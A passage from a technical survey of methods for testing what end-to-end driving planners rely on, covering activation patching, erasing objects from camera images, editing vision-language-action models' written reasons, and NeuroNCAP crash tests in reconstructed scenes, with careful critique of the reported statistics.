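Activation patching can help show which vectors carry the information that matters. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers run a network on two inputs that differ in one chosen respect, called the clean and the corrupted input, and save the internal activations. They then run the corrupted input again, but replace one activation with its value from the clean run. The effect is

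M(corrupted run with the clean activation) − M(corrupted run)

where M is any single number computed from the output, such as the distance the car plans to travel.

Suppose the car plans to stop after 8 m when a van is there and to drive 15 m when an engineer erases the van from the images. She runs the erased version again, but puts back the van's agent query from the original run. If the planned distance falls to 9 m, that one vector accounts for 6 m of the 7 m difference, so it carries most of the information that made the car stop. If the distance only falls to 14 m, the van probably affects the plan mainly through something else, such as the BEV grid or the front-camera features. If she instead zeroed the query in the original scene and the plan barely changed, she couldn't tell whether the van had little effect or affected the plan through another part of the network.

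The main drawback is that each layer and position tested needs an extra run. The method also depends on a clean image edit, because any disturbance from the filled-in patch would affect the comparison.

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 apply activation patching to driving planners. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a related approach, using probes to find the directions in a network's activations that represent what a surrounding vehicle will do, then shifting the activations along them. Some shifts replace a wrong prediction about the vehicle with the correct one, to test whether the car's plan improves. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* instead adjusts features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler parts, and reports predictable changes in steering and braking.

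In the probing study, shifting the activations changed the predicted plan in 36 of 59 cases for one driving model, 37 of 58 for another and 40 of 64 for a third. The researchers conclude that predictions about other vehicles causally affect the car's plan. They detected these changes with another probe, which reads the car's future motion from the network's later activations. The counts show that information about one vehicle affects the network's internal representation of the plan, but they don't measure how many metres the path would move.

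## Erasing one object at a time from the images given to Alpamayo 1

Alpamayo 1 has no agent queries, so an engineer who wants to remove a van has to erase it from the camera images. NVIDIA introduced this VLA under its earlier name in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The paper describes a network that takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short reason for what the car should do, and then generates a path. It generates the path from random noise, much as a diffusion model generates an image, so a different random seed gives a different path for the same images.

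Panda and colleagues erased 3,062 objects, one at a time, from 210 nuScenes images and measured how far Alpamayo 1's planned path moved. They call the resulting image pairs Counter-nuScenes. They also traced some of the removals through the network's layers, but the results here concern only the planned path.

### How the test works

nuScenes consists of 20-second recordings from Boston and Singapore. From each recording, the researchers took the front-camera frame in which an object detector found the most objects, and they kept 210 of these frames. Each frame has between 6 and 32 objects, with an average of about 15. A segmentation network outlined each object, and an inpainting tool from Google's Gemini replaced it with plausible background.

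Choosing the busiest frames provides many objects to test, but also makes it more likely that several call for the same action. Panda and colleagues give the example of a person on a crosswalk and two red lights, which could mask one another's effects.

For each image, the network generates several possible paths, and the researchers average these into one. AD and FD are the average and final displacement between the averaged paths for the original and edited images.

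Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one random path, but the average may be a path that the network never generated. Suppose the network generates six paths for a car approaching a crosswalk. Four stop after 8 m and two continue for 20 m, so the average path ends at 12 m. After the engineer erases a parked car, three paths stop and three continue, and the average path ends at 14 m. FD is 2 m, although the network still generates the same two manoeuvres, and a new seed could produce the same shift without any edit.

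### Differences between classes

The table shows the results for each class with at least 15 objects. The last column gives the share of objects in the class that had the highest AD in their frame.

| Class | Objects | Mean AD | Middle half of AD values | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 m | 0.085–0.763 m | 19.1% |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 m | 0.117–1.003 m | 0% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 m | 0.089–0.703 m | 16.4% |
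| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 m | 0.071–0.624 m | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 m | 0.059–0.643 m | 7.9% |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 m | 0.059–0.565 m | 3.6% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 m | 0.054–0.393 m | 5.0% |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 m | 0.029–0.316 m | 0% |

AD varies much more within each class than between classes. Erasing a car changed the path by 5 to 39 cm for half of the cars, but by 7.8 m for one. A few extreme cases have a large effect on the averages for small classes. Without the bus that had the largest effect, the average for buses would fall from 0.66 m to 0.59 m.

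Random variation also raises these averages. AD can't be negative, so even an object with no effect will usually get a positive score if the sampled paths differ between the two runs. The differences between classes are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

Some of those differences may come from the frames rather than the objects. Traffic lights tend to be at junctions, where the car could stop, continue or turn, so any edit might change the plan more there than on an open road. Fire hydrants have the second-highest mean AD, yet none ranked first in its frame. This could happen if the hydrants were in frames where most removals had a large effect. But there were only 17 hydrants, and even a random ranking would put only about one of them first.

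Rankings help with this problem because they compare objects within the same frame. If class made no difference, about 7% of the objects in each class would rank first. Buses and trucks ranked first more than twice that often, cars less often, and traffic lights and people only slightly more often. So there is fairly good evidence that Alpamayo 1 responds more to large vehicles than to cars, and weaker evidence that it responds more to traffic lights and people than to cars.

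A traffic light's colour seems to matter too. Erasing a red light changed the path by 0.758 m on average, compared with 0.229 m for a green one. The researchers could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights, because the others were overexposed, were seen at night or had no dominant red or green area.

One would expect this if the network stops for red lights, but Panda and colleagues suggest that removing an object may cause a larger shift there because a car waiting at a red light has a more constrained path. If they're right, erasing a parked car from the same frames should also have an unusually large effect. Repainting each red light green would test the effect of colour more directly.

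### Large objects and large edits

Objects with larger masks tended to have a higher AD, but the correlation was weak (Pearson r = 0.25), with mask area accounting for about 6% of the variation in AD. The difference in size was clearer at the top of the rankings, where the highest-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average and the second-highest covered 13,932.

Panda and colleagues conclude that physically larger objects have more influence on the path. But mask area also depends on distance, and a nearby car is more likely to be in the way than a distant one. A larger mask also changes more of the image, so the network may be responding to the background that the inpainting tool generated.

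Mask size can't fully explain the differences in AD, because traffic lights had a higher mean AD than cars even though they usually cover far fewer pixels. In one frame, a pedestrian ranked first with an AD of 0.944 m, although a large car filled most of the image. But for buses and trucks, the effect of the object's size is hard to separate from the effect of the edit's size. The engineer could compare trucks with cars whose masks are equally large, or use a control edit that regenerates a similar area of background without removing anything.

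### Rankings that change with the seed

Panda and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with three random seeds. Only 5.7% of objects had the same AD rank each time, and 39.7% of the top-three objects stayed in the top three. On average, an object's best and worst ranks were 4.7 places apart.

These rankings are still much more stable than random ones. If the rankings were random, an object in a frame with 15 objects would get the same rank in all three runs only 0.4% of the time. A top-three object would stay in the top three 20% of the time in one further run and 4% of the time in two. An object's best and worst ranks would be about 7.5 places apart. So the rankings contain some information about individual objects, but not enough to identify the most important one in a given frame, because a second run could well put a different object first.

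The researchers take the instability as a sign that the network rarely relies on a single object. That may be true of these crowded frames, but the rankings would also change if each object's effect were consistent but small compared with the variation between seeds. Rerunning the unedited images with several seeds would help measure that variation.

Other studies suggest that the variation between seeds could be large. In *BADAS-3.0*, Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo 1, with different seeds. On nuScenes, the average error of the first path it generated ranged from 3.69 to 4.68 m across three seeds. On recordings from NVIDIA's own camera setup, it ranged only from 2.02 to 2.08 m.

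Even with a fixed seed, irrelevant changes to the images can move the plan. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) used the same seed for clean images and images with added noise. With noise typical of camera sensors, Alpamayo 1's average error rose by only 0.01 m, but 18.8% of its paths moved by more than 5 m, measured as the Euclidean length of the change over all 64 waypoints together. A 5 m change spread evenly is about 0.6 m per waypoint, close to the average effect of erasing a bus. The paths that Panda and colleagues compared probably vary less, because each is an average of several, but a shift of half a metre in a single frame is still weak evidence that the erased object mattered.

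Panda and colleagues also found that the top object's AD was typically 2.4 standard deviations above its frame's average, which they interpret as disproportionate influence. However, as in the audit of SparseDrive, the largest of many values will usually stand out. The largest of 15 exponentially distributed values would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The researchers caution that this dominance doesn't reliably belong to one particular object, and suggest that the network may be sensitive to a region of the image.

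### A tennis racket in first place

Some of the top-ranked objects are ones a driver would ignore. In one frame, the object with the largest effect was something the detector had labelled a tennis racket. In another, a ball-shaped fixture beside the road ranked above a person crossing it. A pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path, and a traffic light whose signal wasn't visible ranked above the car directly ahead.

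Panda and colleagues say such cases seem typical, but give examples rather than a count. The rankings change so much between seeds that some odd objects would rank first by chance even if the network usually responded to the right things. Erasing the fixture repeatedly with new seeds would show whether its effect is consistent. If it is, the engineer could check whether the network responds to the fixture itself or to the patch that replaced it.

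Other rankings are less surprising than they look. The researchers count as odd the two frames in which a stop sign ranked first, but a stop sign can be the best reason to stop. The detector can mislabel objects, so the "tennis racket" may have been something else. An engineer would need to look at the image before deciding that the network had relied on something irrelevant.

### Why half the removals improved the best path

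The researchers also compared the network's paths with the one the human driver took. In 1,468 of 2,975 cases, or 49.3%, the closest path's error (minADE) was smaller after they erased an object.

We would expect a result near 50% if the edits moved the best path in a random direction, so this result doesn't show that the network would drive better if it ignored half of what it sees. Suppose the human driver stopped after 10 m and the network's best path stops after 9 m. An edit that moves the stopping point forward by 0.5 m reduces the error, and one that moves it back by 0.5 m increases it. If both are equally likely, half of the edits will seem to improve the plan. Generating new random paths can have the same effect, because the best new path will sometimes happen to be closer to the human driver's.

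Erasing an object can also reduce the error when the network was right to rely on it, because the recorded path is only one of several safe ways to drive through the scene. For instance, the network might brake for a pedestrian slightly earlier than the human driver did. When she is erased, it brakes later and its path is closer to the recorded one, but it was still right to brake for her in the original images.

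Larger shifts were also not associated with larger improvements. Among 360 objects with an AD above 0.516 m, the correlation between AD and the change in error was only 0.03. Panda and colleagues see the 49.3% as a sign that the network uses the whole image and doesn't just track the most safety-critical road user. That may be true, but a network that tracks the right road user could produce the same percentage if its planned paths differed slightly from the human driver's.

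In the most extreme frame, erasing one car reduced the error by 2.49 m, and erasing another reduced it by 1.90 m. The researchers suggest that the network was relying too much on these cars. However, both reductions are measured against the same unedited image. If the network happened to generate unusually poor paths for that image, erasing almost anything would seem to help. One could check this by looking at the other removals in the frame and by rerunning the original image.

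### One still image from one camera

Alpamayo 1 also received much less information than it was designed for. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), the model's documentation, lists the inputs as four frames from each of four cameras and 16 past positions of the car, and says the model was "primarily trained and only tested under this setting". Panda and colleagues supplied a single still image for the front camera and set the input from the other cameras to zero, so the network had one distinct image instead of the usual 16.

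This made the edits simpler, because the researchers didn't have to erase the same car consistently from several views and moments. But it also made the network's input out-of-distribution even before they erased anything. Without a sequence of frames, the input doesn't show how fast a pedestrian is walking or whether the gap to the car ahead is closing. The network might rely more on the front image because it has no other view, or rely less on it and more on its own car's past motion. Comparing the plans for the original and edited images doesn't correct for this, because the input is reduced in both cases.

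Alpamayo 1 does badly on nuScenes even with all four cameras. Goldshmidt and colleagues compared it with their own planner and found that the best of Alpamayo 1's six paths was on average 2.14 m from the recorded path on nuScenes, compared with 1.03 m on NVIDIA's recordings. A single path from the network had an error of 4.78 m on nuScenes, worse than the 3.71 m from assuming that the car would keep its current velocity. On NVIDIA's recordings, the network was far more accurate than this assumption.

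The differences between classes may therefore not hold when Alpamayo 1 runs with its normal input on familiar cameras. Repeating the test on NVIDIA's recordings with all the cameras and frames would help show whether they do, but the edits would have to be consistent across them. Manalu and colleagues keep their edits consistent by erasing the chosen object from every frame and camera view in which it appears.

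## Removing the object that a driving model names as its reason

Before a VLA such as Alpamayo 1 outputs a path, it may write a sentence like "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". An engineer can erase the object it names, here the truck, from the images and check whether the sentence and the path both change. She can also edit the sentence, leave the images unchanged, and check whether the path changes to match.

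Manalu and colleagues ran both tests on three VLAs (Alpamayo 1, Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA) and only the text test on a fourth, ORION.

These models connect their text to the path in different ways. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its path as one sequence of tokens. The Alpamayo models write a single sentence, and a separate diffusion module then generates the path using the language model's internal state. ORION's planner receives a vector from the language model instead of the text.

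### Giving the model a different reason

Manalu and colleagues first let the model write its own text and generate a path. They then edited the text, fed it back as if the model had written it, and generated a new path with the same images and random seed. They made five kinds of edit.

| Edit | What happens to the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing is left | – |
| Filler | Meaningless tokens of the same length replace it | – |
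| Swap | A decision from another scene replaces the original | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to keep up with the car ahead |
| Mistake | A language model rewrites the decision | Nudging left around a truck on the right becomes nudging right around a truck on the left |
| Negate | A fixed template reverses the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes continuing because the way is clear |

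A path can also move just because the wording is different. The researchers therefore included a control edit, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, and subtracted its effect in each scene:

Δ = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the distance between the new path and the path generated from the model's own text. The comparison between models also uses how far the path moved when the camera images were blanked.

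For example, the "mistake" edit moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.639 m more than the paraphrase did, measured as ADE. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 m, so the effect of the edit is about 19.5% of the camera-blanking response (0.639 / 3.28). The table gives all the effects as percentages of that response. The scenes come from DriveLM, which uses nuScenes recordings, and from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

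| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 3.28 m |

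AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to a changed decision. Averaged over their three rows, the first two edits had an effect of about 16%, compared with 3% for the other three. However, AutoVLA did respond to meaning, since the "mistake" edit had an effect of 8 to 10%. Its large reaction to deletion may also come from the unfamiliar input, because it normally writes a reason before its path and may handle an empty space badly.

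Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. All three changes to the decision in the sentence moved its path, but deleting the sentence had barely more effect than rewording it. So the model seems able to produce its usual path without the sentence, though a false sentence can change that path. One explanation is that the images already contain the information in the original sentence.

Alpamayo 1's results are harder to interpret because it reacted strongly to "mistake" but barely to "negate", although both edits reverse the decision. The fixed template may be too unlike the sentences the model learned to write. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 differs from Alpamayo 1 only in having an additional stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. That stage may have made the path more responsive to the text.

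### Whether a fifth of the camera response is small

Manalu and colleagues describe the link between text and path as weak, partly because even the largest change of decision had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras removes the road, the traffic and the signals all at once, whereas the text edit changes one decision. The "mistake" edit still moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.09 m more than the paraphrase did, which could be enough to put the car in the wrong part of the road.

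The percentage also depends on how a model handles blank images. A planner that barely uses its cameras would have a small camera response, so the same text effect would be a larger percentage. The percentages aren't shares of a total, so an effect of 20% doesn't mean the images account for the other 80%.

A more informative comparison would use an image edit that should change the decision in the same way. If the engineer uses the "negate" edit to tell the model that the crosswalk is clear, they could compare its effect with that of erasing the pedestrian from the images.

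The subtraction can also hide an effect, because distances have no direction. Suppose the paraphrase moves the path 0.3 m to the left and the edit moves it 0.3 m to the right. Δ is then zero, although the two new paths are 0.6 m apart. ORION's result of −0.7% for "mistake" therefore doesn't prove that its path doesn't depend on the decision. A large Δ shows that the path moved, but not that it moved in the direction the new text describes.

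### Erasing the named object

For the second test, Manalu and colleagues used each model's own sentence to identify the object to remove. A detector found it in the images, a segmentation network followed its outline from frame to frame, and people corrected the outlines. The removal tool, which they chose by human rating, also erased shadows and reflections. They discarded edits that left clues, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. They kept 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

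The models then generated new text and paths from the edited images. The new text did not treat the missing object as still present in any of the cases. This is encouraging, but the test is not demanding, because any model that describes its images accurately would pass.

The path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 originally planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, its text changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. The researchers inspected the outputs by hand and didn't report how many such cases they found or how much the path changed on average, so we can't tell how common these mismatches are.

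Even if the text and the path had changed together every time, the edited images could have affected the path directly rather than through the text. To separate the two effects, the engineer could pair each set of images with each version of the text. The table gives invented stopping distances for a car that stops behind a truck.

| | Original text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 8 m | 9 m |
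| Truck erased | 14 m | 15 m |

The ordinary removal test gives only the 8 m and the 15 m. In the other two cells, changing the text alone adds 1 m and changing the images alone adds 6 m, so most of the truck's effect doesn't pass through the text.

### Left, right and the shape of the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited scenes in which a model's text described a move to the left or right. They used a language model to label the stated direction and determined the actual direction from the side on which the path ended.

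| Model and dataset | Scenes in which they agree | Median gap between "left" and "right" end points |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | – |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models did no better than a coin toss. The researchers conclude that the models' stated direction provides almost no information about where the path goes.

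But "nudge left" usually describes a move within the lane, and the lane may bend. Suppose a car travels 50 m around a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 m. The bend alone shifts its end point about 50² / (2 × 500) = 2.5 m to the right of its original heading. If the car also nudges 0.5 m to the left, it still ends 2 m to the right, so the scene counts as a contradiction. The paper doesn't describe any correction for this.

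Bends can't easily explain the whole result, because left-hand and right-hand bends should roughly cancel out in the medians. A more serious problem is that when a car nudges around a truck and then returns to the middle of its lane, the manoeuvre may not affect the end point. AutoVLA's end points are 7 m apart, which suggests that its statements more often concern turns or lane changes. If so, the comparison partly reflects the subjects of the models' statements.

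*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) develops a monitor for such mismatches while the car is driving. The difficulty, according to the paper, is that the text often describes a manoeuvre relative to the scene, while the path is a list of raw waypoints. *WorkDrive* (2026) rewards a model in training when its stated manoeuvre matches its path, but it infers the path's direction from average curvature, so it could also mistake a bend in the road for a manoeuvre.

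The engineer could instead measure the car's largest sideways distance from the centre of the lane. She could also check whether the path moved to the right in scenes where the "mistake" edit changed "left" to "right". The paths before and after the edit would be on the same road, so the road's shape would not affect the comparison.

AutoVLA's results also show that a model's path can agree with its stated decision without depending strongly on it. The path nearly always matched the stated direction, but most changes to the decision affected it only weakly. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as input, so an instruction to turn left could produce both the text and the path without one affecting the other.

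### Training models with and without reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) had earlier asked, in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, whether learning to write reasons improves planning. They built a dataset of about 50,000 real driving scenes, with reasoning that GPT-4.1 wrote after seeing the human driver's future path. They then trained versions of the same vision-language model on this data, leaving out different parts for each version. The scores are out of 100 and cover three seconds of driving. In the closed-loop test, other road users didn't react to the car.

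| Training data | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, car's motion and route | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Only the car's motion and route | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasoning made almost no difference to the scores, even when the images were removed too. Removing the information about the car's motion and route made the scores much worse. Song and colleagues propose the "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis", that such models plan mainly from the car's motion and route and that the reasoning is a by-product.

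Equal scores show that reasoning didn't help these models plan better on this benchmark, but the model trained with reasoning may still rely on it. Its planned path could depend on its text even if another model produces the same path without any text.

At least one version of the earlier paper includes a test that changes the text of a finished model, although Manalu and colleagues say the study never did this. In that test, Song and colleagues replaced the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and the closed-loop score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. This supports their hypothesis, although the distance between the two planned paths would have been a more direct measure.

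Another test gives stronger evidence that a model's text can contradict its planned path. The researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre also changed direction, but in every output they inspected from one of their models, the text still justified the original direction.

These results may not apply to the four VLAs above. When Song and colleagues gave their model images from a contradictory scene, its closed-loop score barely changed (92.27). A model that has learned to plan without its images gains little from text that describes them. By contrast, blanking the cameras moved the four VLAs' paths by 2.4 to 3.3 m.

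### Describing the change in words

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes the altered scene in a question instead of editing the images. For instance, the cameras show a green light, and the question asks what the car would do if the light were red. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes and 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes. A language model with tools for checking collisions and lanes generated these paths, since no human driver had faced the altered scenes.

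The models often planned much the same path whether or not the question described a change. This was true of 98.7% of ORION's paths, compared with 34.0% of Alpamayo 1.5's. WiseAD did best, but only 48.7% of its paths changed meaningfully in the right direction. Across the 13 models tested, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of ordinary planned paths.

With this design, researchers can test changes that would be hard to draw, and can compare a model's answer with its path. But it can't show how the model would respond to a real red light, because the images still show a green one. A planner may be right to follow its cameras when they conflict with a sentence. An unchanged path could mean that the model doesn't understand the question, that its text doesn't affect its path, or that the images affect the path more than the text does.

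Chembu and colleagues also edited Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning directly in one scene, where the car was accelerating through a green light. They gave the model five different reasons, including ones for emergency braking and for turning left or right. Its path didn't change, and they conclude that the reasoning is "functionally decorative".

This seems to conflict with the 14.5 to 19.5% effects that Manalu and colleagues found for the same model. Their evidence is stronger because it comes from 349 driving events, three random seeds and a paraphrase control. The text may have had no effect in the single scene because the images left little doubt about what to do. However, the five reasons also had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5's path when the researchers hid both the images and the car's past motion, which left the text as the main source of information about the scene. The inserted text may therefore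 never have reached the part of the model that generates the path. Finding at least one scene where inserted text does change the path would help rule this out.

### Making the path follow the text

Developers argue for written reasoning mainly because it could help in rare situations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author from NVIDIA, gives the example of a fallen tree that blocks the lane. Few recordings show what to do, but a model with general knowledge could work out that the next lane is clear and that it may cross the broken centre line. On this view, tests on ordinary driving may understate the value of reasoning, because a planner can handle most ordinary scenes without it.

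A driving model's reasoning can help only if it affects the path. According to Chembu and colleagues, NVIDIA trained Alpamayo with a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the path. Foutter and colleagues argue that agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because a model can write text that matches its path while computing the path some other way. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check each step from the images through the reasoning to the path, and used the results as a reward. On recordings from Germany, 61.4% of the outputs from the model trained with this reward were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded mainly for accurate paths, but its average path error was about 4% higher.

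They also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model responded correctly in both text and path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three and could easily be chance. Both models failed in more than 90% of scenes.

Other developers change how the text reaches the planner. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the car maker XPeng, replaces the sentences with two to six special tokens that the model uses to produce the path. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) turns the stated decision into one of four commands (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) with a target value, such as the speed to reach. Its planner learns from the expert's path and from versions of it with different speeds, each paired with the matching command. The same scene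 then has several correct paths, so the planner needs the command to determine which one to produce.

In closed-loop simulation on a subset of ten routes, Commit2Drive's planned path contradicted its stated speed decision in 1.8% of frames. The rate for an earlier model, MindDrive, was 83.5%. In a separate comparison, removing the alternative paths from training raised the mismatch from 2.0% to 25.0%. When Zhang and colleagues forced a different decision, the path followed it in at least 99% of frames, so the path depends on the decision and doesn't merely agree with it.

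The car's motion still differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, because the model replans at every step and the car carries out only the start of each plan. The method also covers speed but not steering, and it makes the path match the decision, but not necessarily the stated reason. If the model writes that it will slow down for a pedestrian, the planned path will slow the car, but a parked van may have caused the decision. The engineer would still have to erase the pedestrian and check whether the decision changes.

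## Editing reconstructions of recorded drives

An engineer can delete a van from a neural reconstruction once and then render every camera view without it. She can also render views from places the recording car never went, so a planner can drive through the edited scene in closed loop.

### From a recording to an editable scene

Most reconstructions take one of two forms. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that outputs the colour and density at any point in the scene. Gaussian splatting builds the scene from many soft-edged blobs called Gaussians. Each Gaussian has a position, a rotation, a size along each axis, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction (*Gaussian Splatting is an Effective Data Generator for 3D Object Detection*, 2025). A fitting algorithm projects the Gaussians into each camera's view, compares the result with the recorded images and adjusts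 the Gaussians to reduce the difference.

To colour a pixel, the renderer goes through the Gaussians along the line of sight from front to back. The i-th Gaussian adds

c_i × α_i × (1 − α_1) × … × (1 − α_{i−1})

where c is its colour and α its opacity at that pixel. If a van's Gaussian has an opacity of 0.9, the wall behind it can contribute at most 10% of the pixel's colour. Once the engineer deletes the van, the wall determines the whole colour. The result will look right if the cameras recorded that part of the wall from another position. If the van hid it throughout the drive, the reconstruction contains no information about it.

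Gaussians with fixed positions can't represent a moving car, so systems such as *DrivingGaussian++* (2025) model the static background and the moving objects separately. A vehicle's Gaussians usually move with a three-dimensional box that has a position and heading for each moment. An engineer can delete the vehicle by leaving out its Gaussians, or move it by changing the box. *Real2Sim* (2026) shows a black car shifted from the left lane to the centre lane, a white car rotated by 15 degrees, and a copy of a car placed two car-lengths further on.

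### A car on a collision course

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) edited reconstructed drives to build crash tests modelled on Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme for new cars. They reconstructed 14 nuScenes recordings with NeuRAD, a NeRF-based renderer. For each test, they removed all moving road users, then put one vehicle back in, on a collision course with the planner's car. The two would collide after about four seconds if the planner's car kept its speed and steering angle.

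There are three types of scenario:

- **Stationary:** the vehicle stands in the car's lane, so the car can brake or steer around it.
- **Frontal:** an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the lane. Braking only softens the impact, so the car has to steer away.
- **Side:** a vehicle crosses from a perpendicular direction. The car can brake, or speed up and steer slightly to pass it.

The simulator then renders the camera images, the planner outputs a path, a controller turns the path into steering and acceleration, a vehicle model calculates the car's new position, and the cycle repeats. The other vehicle follows a fixed path and doesn't react. Ljungbergh and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the vehicle's position, heading and speed.

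A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise, the score is

4 × max(0, 1 − v_i / v_r)

where v_i is the speed of the impact and v_r is what it would have been if the car had taken no action. If the car would have hit a stationary vehicle at 10 m/s but brakes and hits it at 4 m/s, it scores 2.4.

### UniAD and VAD in 2024

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, each with and without the post-processing that UniAD uses to shift its path away from other road users. VAD has no such step, so the researchers added a version of it. They also tested a simple rule that uses each network's detections. Under this rule, the car drives at constant speed and brakes if a detected object is within 2 m of the car's centre line and less than two seconds ahead.

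| | Average score | Crashes, stationary | Crashes, frontal | Crashes, side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD without post-processing | 0.73 | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with post-processing | 1.84 | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD without post-processing | 0.66 | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with post-processing | 2.75 | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 2.65 | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
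| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 2.67 | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

The braking rule avoided more than 90% of the stationary vehicles, so the networks must usually have detected them. Without post-processing, the planned paths still ran into most of them. In all three types of scenario, UniAD detected the vehicle in at least 83% of cases at distances of 5 to 25 m. The network held the information but mostly didn't use it to plan a safe path, which can also be true when a probe succeeds.

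Post-processing helped most with stationary vehicles. But it adjusts each waypoint separately, so it sometimes pushed waypoints to the wrong side of the obstacle, and the car steered into it and accelerated just before impact.

If an engineer deletes a vehicle from the scene, UniAD's final path may change only because the post-processing step no longer has to avoid that vehicle. To test whether the network's own path depends on the vehicle, she has to compare the network's paths with and without it before post-processing.

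### Scores of later planners

NeuroNCAP scores vary widely among planners tested in 2025 and 2026. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) reports an average score of 2.25 and a collision rate of 59.4% for its model, and describes these results as substantially better than those of earlier methods. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports 2.38 in frontal scenarios, compared with 1.44 for VAD with post-processing. *ImagiDrive* (2025) attributes gains of 0.62 and 0.38 points to a loop in which the planner generates images of the future and then plans again.

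The best recent results are in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026). The team tested the published versions of SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, then retrained both on scenes designed to make them crash.

| | Score, published version | Collision rate | Score after retraining | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 4.01 | 28.0% | 4.64 | 12.2% |
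| DiffusionDrive | 3.62 | 37.5% | 4.39 | 19.2% |

SparseDrive, from 2024, scores far higher here than the result *Reasoning-VLA* presents as an advance more than a year later. The papers may have set up the benchmark differently, so their scores don't give a reliable ranking. SparseDrive also checks its candidate paths for collisions, which may help it much as post-processing helped VAD.

Seyam and colleagues counted a vehicle as detected if DiffusionDrive had detected it in at least half of the relevant frames. By this measure, it had detected the vehicle in 95.9% of the collisions, and they conclude that planning is the weak point. However, it had also detected the vehicle in 93% of all tests, so the figure for collisions would be high even if detection were unrelated to crashing. Crash rates are more informative. Their figures imply that DiffusionDrive crashed in about 30% of tests where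 it had detected the vehicle and about 17% of those where it hadn't. The second rate is probably lower because most of the missed vehicles were in the easier stationary scenarios.

For each planner, the researchers generated 50 scenes in which another vehicle's path was hard for that planner to avoid, and paired each scene with a safe escape path. They rendered the scenes with a video generator and retrained only the planning layers on them. The retrained planners avoided many of the crashes, so the features from the unchanged perception layers must already have contained enough information to do so. Average error on ordinary nuScenes drives rose by only 0.06 m for SparseDrive and less than 0.01 m for DiffusionDrive, which suggests that the planners had not simply become more cautious everywhere.

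*CriticalScenes* (2026) also turns ordinary recordings into collision courses and uses them both to train planners and to test them.

### Faster rendering and traffic that reacts

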